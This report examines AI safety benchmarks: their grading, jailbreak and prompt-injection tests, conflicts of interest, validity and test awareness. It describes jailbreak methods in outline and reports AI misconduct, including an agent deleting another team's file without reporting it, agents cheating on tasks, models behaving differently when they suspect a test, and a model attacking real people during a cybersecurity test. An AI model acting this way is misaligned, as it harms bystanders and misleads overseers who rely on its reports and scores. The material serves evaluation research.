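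MLCommons tested each of Mistral's two models with and without a filter that moderates its output. It graded both Fair without the filter and Good with it. This matters for dividing responsibility because a deployer that leaves out the filter is selling a less safe product than the developer's best grade suggests.

The only system to receive the lowest grade, Poor, was OLMo, which comes from a nonprofit rather than a company. MLCommons chose it as a control, partly because it was older and had less safety training, to show that the test was difficult.

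MLCommons picked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because they were of the greatest public interest, and Mistral in preparation for a French version of the test. Companies that sponsored the work could choose to include their systems. No model from Elon Musk's xAI or from a Chinese developer was on the list.

Developers that want to advertise a grade may not train a chatbot to refuse the benchmark's topics merely to raise its score. They must state the version of the benchmark and label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. The product they advertise must also have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested, so a pharmacy that adds its own instructions to a model graded Very Good must present the resulting system as untested.

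MLCommons can enforce the rules by publicly correcting the record, restricting the use of its trademarks or permanently banning a system. These penalties work on a company that wants to publicize its grade, but a ban doesn't punish a company that would rather not have one.

### The jailbreak test

AILuminate's prompts are mild compared with what a determined attacker would try. In an early study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval let a program revise its prompts in response to a model's answers, and the share of prompts that worked rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

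In October 2025 MLCommons published a draft benchmark, version 0.5, for jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model ignore its safety training. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) gave 39 systems 1,200 of the practice prompts, first as written and then in several disguised forms. They call the resulting drop in the share of safe answers the Resilience Gap. On average, the share fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. Twenty-nine systems dropped by one grade, six dropped by two and four kept their grade.

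MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* sets the boundaries between grades at 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3% of answers violating the standard. The reference system's violation rate must therefore have been about 15.4%. A system could violate the standard in more than a fifth of its answers and still be graded Good, which is not what most buyers would take the word to mean.

The draft also used a weaker judge, a single language model instead of the group. Goel and colleagues tested five candidate judges on 921 examples with known answers. One wrongly flagged only 1.3% of safe answers but missed 84.8% of violations. Another missed only 11.4% of violations but wrongly flagged 75.9% of safe answers. They chose a judge that missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe answers. MLCommons says these error rates are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

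The results suggest that the judge's error rate varied between systems. If it had wrongly flagged 29.7% of every system's safe answers, even a system that resisted every attack would have had a reported rate of 29.7%, too high for a Good. But of the three systems graded Very Good before the attacks, one fell to Fair and the other two fell only to Good. The judge must have been more accurate on those two systems' answers than on the examples. This variation is hardly a fault in a draft, but a developer could use it to challenge any penalty based on the grade.

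While a benchmark is in development, MLCommons tests only openly released models and withholds their names. It privately describes the attacks to the owners of the tested systems so they can make repairs, but customers cannot tell which of the 39 tested systems to avoid. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons said it planned to release a full version of the benchmark, with public leaderboards, in the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026, its website still listed only the draft, with the names withheld.

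### Averages and refusals

A chatbot that refused every request would get a grade of Excellent from AILuminate, because the test contains no harmless questions, where refusing would count as a failure. Other benchmarks are designed to correct for this.

HELM Safety, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models introduced in November 2024, averages five older tests:

- BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that reveal social stereotypes.
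- SimpleSafetyTests makes plainly dangerous requests.
- HarmBench covers a broad range of harmful requests and is often used to test resistance to jailbreaks.
- XSTest mixes dangerous requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.
- Anthropic Red Team reuses conversations in which people tried to provoke an earlier model into harmful answers.

Each test yields a score between 0 and 1, where 1 is best. Recent models cluster between 0.90 and 0.98, but they differ more than this narrow range suggests. A model at 0.90 is five times as far from a perfect score as one at 0.98. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that scored 0.99 on four of the tests and 0.60 on HarmBench would average 0.91, which is still within that range. The five separate scores are therefore a better starting point than the average for questioning a developer.

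*Toward a safer future* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a newer index on 1 December. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own that uses common jailbreak techniques. The company pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type, then averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, giving more weight to the refusals. For now, the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and omits bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement.

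The index and AILuminate treat safety filters differently. MLCommons graded Mistral's models with and without a filter. Artificial Analysis tests closed models as their developers serve them, but it runs open models without a filter because a motivated attacker can remove one. A pharmacy that uses an open model with a good filter would therefore learn more from AILuminate, while a government worried about criminals downloading the same model would learn more from the index.

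### The price of breaking a model

The AI Security Leaderboard is more explicitly aimed at accountability. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, launched it on 29 July 2026 "to drive accountability", according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into components and wrote software to recombine them. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models, asking for help with cyberattacks or with weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

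FAR.AI calls an attack a "universal jailbreak" if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology. The score is the estimated cost of finding one with FAR.AI's software. It was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for cyberattacks alone, and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

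A dollar figure is easier to grasp than a ratio to a reference model, and it accounts for attackers trying more than once. However, it is not a market price. FAR.AI says that skilled attackers could find many more ways to break a model, and that it held some attacks back. Because of the three-quarters threshold, a model that complied with 70% of the requests under every attack would count as unbroken.

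The leaderboard came with a Minimal Standard, a list of attacks that a leading model should withstand. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, claims only that a model that fails the standard lacks the best protection available. A model that passes may still be insecure. It seems right to read most safety tests this way.

FAR.AI built the standard from defences that other developers already use so, unlike the maker of the skin-cancer program, a company that fails cannot easily call its failures unavoidable. It could still reply that its rivals are more secure because they refuse more legitimate questions from chemists and programmers, and the headline costs do not show whether that is true.

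FAR.AI names each model and version it tests, but newer versions soon replace them. By mid-November, Google and OpenAI had both released newer models. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models appear, and it will have to do so often for the results to describe the models people use.

### Tests of agents

AI agents carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, so they can do damage without giving a forbidden answer. The safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a test of "reward hacking", or cheating to complete an ordinary task. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

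The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The test has only 25 scenarios, so one or two awkward ones can change a score a lot, and repeating them does not add new situations. The test can't reliably rank models with similar scores, but a gap between 4% and 63% is far too large to be due to chance. A forum could reasonably ask Google to explain it.

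The ranking of developers changes with the hazard. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document. A single safety grade for each developer would hide these differences.

The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test items private. For its tests of help with chemical and biological weapons, it reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In the chemical test, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second.

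Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people look for new attacks. In November 2026 more than 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Such contests combine persistent human red-teaming with enough attempts to compare models.

### Who runs the tests and who pays

MLCommons has the US tax status of a nonprofit business association, and its board includes academics and both small and large companies. Anyone may join the working group that developed AILuminate, and the group made its design decisions by consensus. Its three chairs come from Google, Stanford University and Eindhoven University of Technology. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reported that the group included experts from Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose models MLCommons graded.

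It is unclear from the grades whether participation helped these companies. Their models were all graded Good or Very Good, but the companies also have large safety teams. A more plausible worry is that participation makes the rules more lenient for everyone. The choice of reference guarantees that some models are graded Good, bad medical advice is excused if it comes with a disclaimer, and draft results are anonymous. MLCommons has a respectable reason for each of these choices. Still, a group that works by consensus will find it hard to adopt a rule that most of its members' products would fail. MLCommons also held no public comment period in which outsiders could object.

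Stanford is more independent of the developers, but not entirely. Percy Liang, who directs its centre, is one of AILuminate's chairs. At its launch, HELM Safety used models from OpenAI and Meta as judges while ranking both companies' products. One of its five tests uses data that Anthropic collected. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind its index with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models, and let industry partners identify the harms of most concern. So the partners influenced what the index measures, even if they have no say over the scores.

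FAR.AI did not name a funder when it announced its leaderboard. It also tests safeguards for some developers before and after release, which gives it expertise but also a reason to stay on good terms with them. The low scores it published for Google and xAI suggest that this has not made it reluctant to criticize developers.

Gray Swan has the most direct commercial conflict. Faisal reports that it sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks, though it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It still ranked an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, as the easiest to break of the 24 in its November results. That is reassuring, but outsiders can see only the bad results that a tester chooses to publish. Gray Swan promises to test every new release and publish every result, so outsiders can ask why if a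 major model comes out and no report follows.

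## Studies of the tests: do the scores measure safety?

A tester with no conflict of interest can still measure the wrong thing. An AILuminate grade, for example, has good construct validity as a measure of whether a model adds disclaimers to medical advice, but very little as a measure of whether it gets the dose right. Wang, Han and colleagues note in *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) that validity belongs to a particular use of a score rather than to the test itself. Several groups of researchers have studied the tests to find out which uses are valid.

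### Faults in 210 benchmarks

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched preprints and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and a word such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They discarded papers that did not introduce a safety benchmark and classified the rest in batches. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

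| Feature | Benchmarks out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 |
| Does not distinguish mild harms from severe ones | 174 |
| Tests only known risks with known triggers | 170 |
| Relies mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates | 166 |
| Uses only isolated, single exchanges | 143 |
| Does not document its own blind spots | 138 |
| Does not tie its definitions to an established framework, regulation or social standard | 131 |

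The counts depend on the coders' judgement, and Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat them as trends. Some of the features also have a purpose, since a fixed list of single questions makes scores comparable. Ignoring severity is harder to defend, because if a benchmark counts an insulting joke and a workable recipe for nerve gas as one failure each, readers can't tell from the score how serious the failures are. Only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that distinguished levels of harm included a principled reason for where the lines were drawn.

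Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, including that benchmark makers look for unforeseen failures, weigh harms by frequency and severity, and ask the people affected whether the test scenarios resemble what happens to them. They tried the weighting in several worked examples.

The first example combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on the benchmark AIR-Bench 2024 with how often each subject comes up in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. AIR-Bench 2024 takes its risk categories from government regulations and company policies.

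| Subject | Requests refused | Share of real queries | Requests not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |

The refusal rates lie within 18 percentage points of one another, but the last column varies a thousandfold. That column is only a rough guide to exposure, because WildChat does not represent all users and real requests may be milder than the benchmark's. It also leaves out severity, and eleven bad answers about self-harm could easily matter more than 11,500 about sex.

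A second example converts a failure rate into money. When testers used known jailbreaks to ask GPT-4 Turbo for copyrighted material, about 0.6% of the attempts succeeded. Yu and colleagues imagine a platform that handles 3.65 million queries a year. They assume that 1% of the queries are attempts of this kind, that 0.2% of the successes lead to a lawsuit or a payment, and that a typical award is $31,591:

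3,650,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.002 × $31,591 ≈ $14,000 a year

They present the result only as an order of magnitude, and even that may be too precise. The 1% covers jailbreaks on every subject. The $31,591 is a midpoint on a logarithmic scale, but the calculation should use the average award, which must be a good deal higher because a few awards run into the millions. The useful part is the list of five factors. A benchmark supplies one of them, and an insurer or regulator would have to find the other four elsewhere.

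The third example is a small benchmark of conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about a suicide attempt that caused an injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a good response in 12.5% of cases. Yet the estimated monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The burden per conversation was somewhat higher for Claude Sonnet 5. The total is more useful for deciding which company a regulator should question first, and the figure per conversation for judging which company took more care. Both figures are imprecise because a language model graded the responses, and its ratings matched an expert's on only 77% of a sample of 30.

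### Safetywashing

A safety score can also improve without anyone having worked on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how often this might happen. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that varied most between models. They used this sum, which captured about 71% of the variation, as each model's capabilities score.

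Next, they ranked the same models on a range of safety benchmarks and compared the rankings. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They adjusted every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | A high score means that the model | Correlation with capabilities |
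|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | resists the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | does not fall back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
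| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS behaves like another test of ability. A developer could raise its ETHICS score by training a larger model and then advertise the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

The property can still matter when the correlation is high. The pharmacy's customers would be better off with a model that repeated fewer misconceptions about medicines, whatever the reason. But a forum judging the developer's conduct needs to know what the developer did for safety, and it would learn little about that from the score. The cause of the correlation is also uncertain. Some of it could reflect real safety work, because companies that can afford the largest models can usually afford the largest safety teams.

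Nor does a low correlation make a benchmark good. A test that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

How closely a calibration score tracks accuracy can depend on its formula. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, correlated at 0.96 with accuracy. The score is the sum of the calibration error and a term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right. When Ren and colleagues used the calibration error alone, the correlation fell to 0.20.

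"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to general capabilities. That fraction depends heavily on what counts as a safety benchmark. The paper included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use it to study how people might supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Few buyers would mistake a GPQA score for a safety grade. Scores on the tests most like AILuminate, in which a user asks for help with something harmful, had low or negative correlations with general capabilities, so the charge of safetywashing, or presenting capability gains as safety progress, hardly applies to them.

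The models in that study are now very old. Later researchers have run different tests on newer models instead of repeating the original, with mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general quality. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model did better on a knowledge test, with a correlation of −0.47. The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed the averages for each model and each language.

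Wang and colleagues found that the correlation between a benchmark's scores and general capabilities can depend on the scoring rule. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and judges whether each is unsafe. Models' ability to classify both safe and unsafe records correctly had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, while the correlation for recognising harmless records was 0.16. It makes sense to check each benchmark separately, and Ren and colleagues recommended reporting the correlation with capabilities for every new one.

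### Whether benchmarks agree

Benchmarks that all measure safety should rank models in roughly the same order. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, on the same 18 models. InjecAgent measures whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22.

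Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models. It was near the bottom on InjecAgent, and on R-Judge it correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records. Its AgentHarm score may be partly due to limited ability, since AgentHarm counts a result as safe when the agent attempts a harmful task but fails.

Tests of different behaviours can disagree without any of them being wrong, just as a car can do well in a frontal crash and badly in a rollover. A developer therefore cannot use a good score on one test to dismiss a bad score on another.

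Small samples make such comparisons unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

Shaik, Li and Luo (August 2026) reported a much larger experiment in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*. They studied small models, which companies use where speed, cost or privacy matters most. They ran five benchmarks on 26 models with at most 4 billion parameters, for a total of more than 740,000 evaluations. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, has right and wrong answers. For the other four, AIR-Bench 2024, SALAD-Bench, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, they used automated judging to score each response 1 if it was safe, 0 if harmful and 0.5 if neither.

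The rankings differed considerably from test to test. Google's Gemma 2 2B did well on HarmBench, BBQ and AIR-Bench, while Llama 3.2 led on SimpleSafetyTests. Larger models were not consistently safer. One model scored close to zero on BBQ mainly because it often began its replies with words like "Okay" instead of giving the letter of an answer.

The bigger problem was the middle category. On HarmBench, a GPT judge scored 55% of the responses from 16 models at 0.5, often because they were incoherent or off topic. Suppose one model answers every dangerous request with gibberish, while another refuses half of them and fully helps with the rest. Both score 0.5, though only the second would help a criminal. The first model's score rises to 1 if the tester counts the middle category as safe and falls to 0 if the tester counts it as harmful.

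Shaik and colleagues recalculated the rankings under several such rules. On HarmBench, the gap between a model's best and worst position averaged 7.4 places out of 16. On SimpleSafetyTests, where the prompts are short and only 6% of responses fell in the middle, it averaged less than one place. They propose publishing the share of ambiguous responses and multiplying the average score by the share of clear ones. The gibberish model would then get 0 and the other would keep its 0.5. This avoids rewarding incoherence but gives the more dangerous model the better score, so publishing all three shares separately seems wiser.

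Nobody checked the ambiguous responses by hand. Larger models produce far fewer of them, at least on AIR-Bench, so the instability is mostly a reason to distrust rankings of small models.

### Contamination, saturation and tuning to the test

Even a valid test can become unreliable if its items leak into a model's training data, a problem called contamination. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had accidentally got into the model's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of its results. BIG-bench tests ability, so a leak can give away the answers. A leaked list of dangerous requests has no answer key, so it does less harm unless the developer also trains the model to refuse those particular requests. Outsiders can rarely check for contamination, because most leading developers do not publish their training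 data.

The usual defence is to keep prompts private or write new ones. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends both, and suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task it has not yet been shown. But outsiders cannot inspect private prompts for mistakes.

A test is saturated when nearly all models score so high that it no longer separates them. HELM Safety's clustered scores are a mild case. Wang and colleagues found a clearer one when they tried a well-known jailbreak called AIM, which asks the model to play an amoral character. Half of the 22 models refused every request. When the researchers added two other jailbreaks and averaged the results, no model had a perfect score.

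A saturated test is still useful as a minimum standard. If almost every model withstands AIM, the developer of a new model that doesn't should explain why.

Writing new prompts helps against both contamination and saturation. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) uses AI agents to write them as governments regulate new risks. When the models themselves responded to the prompts, scores ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 because their developers' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The filters protect people who use those services, but these two scores do not measure the safety of the models themselves.

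New prompts also make it harder to compare results over time, because a lower score may only mean that the questions got harder. Testers can solve this by running the old models on the new prompts. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, retested old models when it expanded its set of tasks.

Tuning to the test means improving the score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the answer they prefer, and it ranked second. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and released a different one to the public. The public version ranked far lower when the leaderboard's operators tested it. Ren and colleagues had counted Chatbot Arena among their measures of alignment, or how well a model does what people want.

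The best defence here is to test the product that customers get, as MLCommons requires of developers that advertise a grade. A tester should also avoid scoring rules that reward a trick. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Of R-Judge's records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that calls everything unsafe has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its score is

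F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69

This beat five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging the success rates on safe and unsafe records would give the program 0.5, no better than guessing.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to switch on their full pollution controls only when they detected an emissions test, so the cars passed in the laboratory but polluted more on the road. An AI model might also behave differently when it detects a test, even if nobody planned it. Its training data includes descriptions of safety tests, and test scenarios often look invented, both of which could help it recognize a test.

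Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These evaluations look for behaviour the developer did not intend, such as deceiving the user or evading supervision.

A score predicts what a model will do in use only if the model behaves in much the same way during the test. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, a good score overstates its safety by an unknown amount. The 96% figure does not show that this happened, because a model can raise the possibility of a test, dismiss it and carry on as usual. But it removes a reason for confidence in the score, because the model showed suspicion in nearly every case.

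Anthropic had an investigator examine transcripts of its own audits, using tools for reading the model's internal activity. Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says almost nothing about how, or how much, the behaviour changed. The criticism is fair, because readers can't correct for an error without knowing its direction.

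A model could also hide an ability. Apollo Research, a nonprofit, gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove its knowledge. OpenAI reports that the model answered correctly anyway. In 52% of the samples, however, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a version of the test without the threat. This comparison is better than a count of suspicious remarks because it shows both what the model noticed and how it answered.

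Suspicion that a scenario isn't real can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the episode in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

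Newer models behaved better in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the models were trained better or were more aware of being tested. If the developer and a government laboratory cannot settle why a score improved, a customer cannot work it out from the score.

### What a test can prove

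One confirmed failure proves that a model can fail in that way, but even a long run of passes can only put a limit on how often it is likely to. If a chatbot gives safe answers to 12,000 independent prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 0.025%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99975^12,000, or about 5%. That still allows an average of up to 250 unsafe answers per million similar questions.

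The calculation applies only to questions like those in the test, so it doesn't cover new methods of attack or conversations that go wrong gradually. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe two problems that a test of single exchanges cannot reveal: attackers who spread a harmful request over many innocent-looking messages, and agents that store false information in one session and act on it in a later one.

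A reported failure also needs checking, because the judge may have flagged a safe answer or the task may be faulty. Reading the answer and running the prompt again will usually show whether the failure was real.

### Proposed repairs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on running and reporting automated benchmarks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The guidance is meant to make evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. Validity is the hardest of the three to achieve. If testers disclose their methods, others can repeat the work and get the same score, but that score may still depend on the disclaimers in a model's answers rather than the doses it gives.

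A similar document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly does not cover how to interpret results. That is understandable for a technical manual, but disputes over accountability will mostly be about what the results mean.

OpenAI gives outside evaluators more specific advice. They should state in their report whether the test supports the claim that a model has some ability, that a safeguard withstands attack, or that one model outperforms another. A test of a safeguard requires the strongest attack that a realistic opponent could mount. A comparison requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, and either the same tools or a fixed choice of them. When AISI raised the budget in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text), the models' performance rose by up to 59%.

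OpenAI also wants evaluators to read samples of the results every time, looking for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers threw out the successes it had achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

OpenAI has an interest in how others test its products, but much of this advice would make its safeguards look weaker, which makes the advice more credible. The main gap, which OpenAI admits, is that the guidance does not try to settle how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, where a model's awareness of being tested matters most.

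### Which uses survive

A score is still most useful to someone who wants to confront a developer with a particular failure. The developer can check the failure by running the prompt, and it counts as a failure even if the benchmark as a whole doesn't measure safety. The possibility that the model knew it was being tested is a weak excuse, because a real situation can look just as artificial.

Comparing one model with and without a safeguard is also a good way to measure the safeguard's effect. Both versions use the same model, so a better score can't come from greater general ability. The tester still has to check that the safeguard doesn't block harmless requests too, and that the judge scores both versions by the same standard.

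Comparisons between developers are weaker because, unless the gap is large, a different judge or a different rule for ambiguous answers might reverse the ranking. More serious consequences should require stronger evidence. A journalist can reasonably ask for an explanation after one bad result, but a regulator should repeat the test before imposing a fine.

Nobody can use a benchmark to certify that a model is safe, but people are tempted to do so when it gives a single grade for "safety". The pharmacy could sensibly use published scores to rule out models that fail badly, but it would still have to test the finished chatbot itself.

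## Interviews and disclosures: who uses and reports safety benchmarks

People who work with AI models already use benchmarks mostly to rule models out. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024, eight working in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviews covered AI benchmarks of every kind, not only safety tests. They found that a bad score could be enough to reject a model, but that a good score did not settle whether to release it.

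### How companies use the scores

The interviewees disagreed about how much a bad score matters. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, while a software developer said they had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. A scientist who built safety tests for a company described a response between these extremes, in which colleagues looked for the mistake when a score fell and some worked late to swap in a better version of the model before release.

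That is a real consequence, but nobody outside the company imposed it or needed to know about it. Academic research comes closer to having a forum in Bovens's sense. One interviewee said that a paper whose method doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published, so reviewers can punish a low score. The interviewees who worked on products described nobody with a similar role.

When safety was at stake, the interviewees wanted tests that resembled actual use. A researcher who studied medical benchmarks had found that multiple-choice scores poorly predicted how a model would do in a clinic. The company scientist objected to public benchmarks because his employer defined safety in its own policy and no outside test matched it. Setting its own definition is reasonable as engineering, since a children's app and a tool for chemists need different rules, but a developer that writes both the definition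 and the test is accountable only to itself.

Hardy and colleagues found their interviewees through professional contacts, recommendations and social media. Only two were women, and few had decided against using benchmarks. The interviews took place shortly before MLCommons and Stanford published their first safety rankings, so the study cannot show whether anyone now chooses a model by its AILuminate grade.

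### What benchmark makers know about their users

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Four worked in industry at the time and one at a university. One of the five thought safety benchmarks could hold developers accountable independently of the developers' own work. She also suggested governments could use them to put regulations into practice. Yet she had often found published safety benchmarks "quite lacking", and worried they could give developers a false sense of safety.

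Another, more sceptical participant said that nothing clear follows from a good or bad score, except that a company with a good score can call its product okay. He thought companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

Industry participants evaluated their own companies' systems with red-teaming, records of what users had typed, and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks. They kept changing their methods as new problems appeared, and the results informed important company decisions. Outsiders rarely see such tests, so they often cannot check the evaluations that most influence a product.

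Participants often did not know whether anyone used the benchmarks they had published. One had put his on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether any developer had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving it but lost the incentive. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark. He gave each set of prompts an expiry date because he expected new models to learn the prompts soon after publication. The others had made no updates and planned none, although they knew about the validity problems that make old tests misleading. A developer that scores badly on a neglected benchmark can say, perhaps correctly, that the test is out of date.

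Five interviews can show that an attitude exists, but not how common it is. Li and colleagues also recruited mainly through their own networks and social media, and people may describe their own work too favourably. The finding about internal tests is more credible than the one about updates, because Hardy and colleagues heard much the same from a larger group. The latter may apply mainly to benchmarks made by small research teams, since an organisation like MLCommons plans for updates from the start.

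Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body such as NIST could collect information on who uses which benchmark and pass it on to the benchmarks' makers. This would be fairly cheap and would help makers decide whether a benchmark is worth maintaining.

### What developers report

The public can usually learn about a developer's internal tests only from what the developer chooses to publish. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, recorded whether the developers of seven well-known models had reported results on nine benchmarks of general ability and nine of safety or other aspects of responsible AI.

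| Model | Developer | Ability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Safety and responsibility benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | Mistral | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 0 | 0 |

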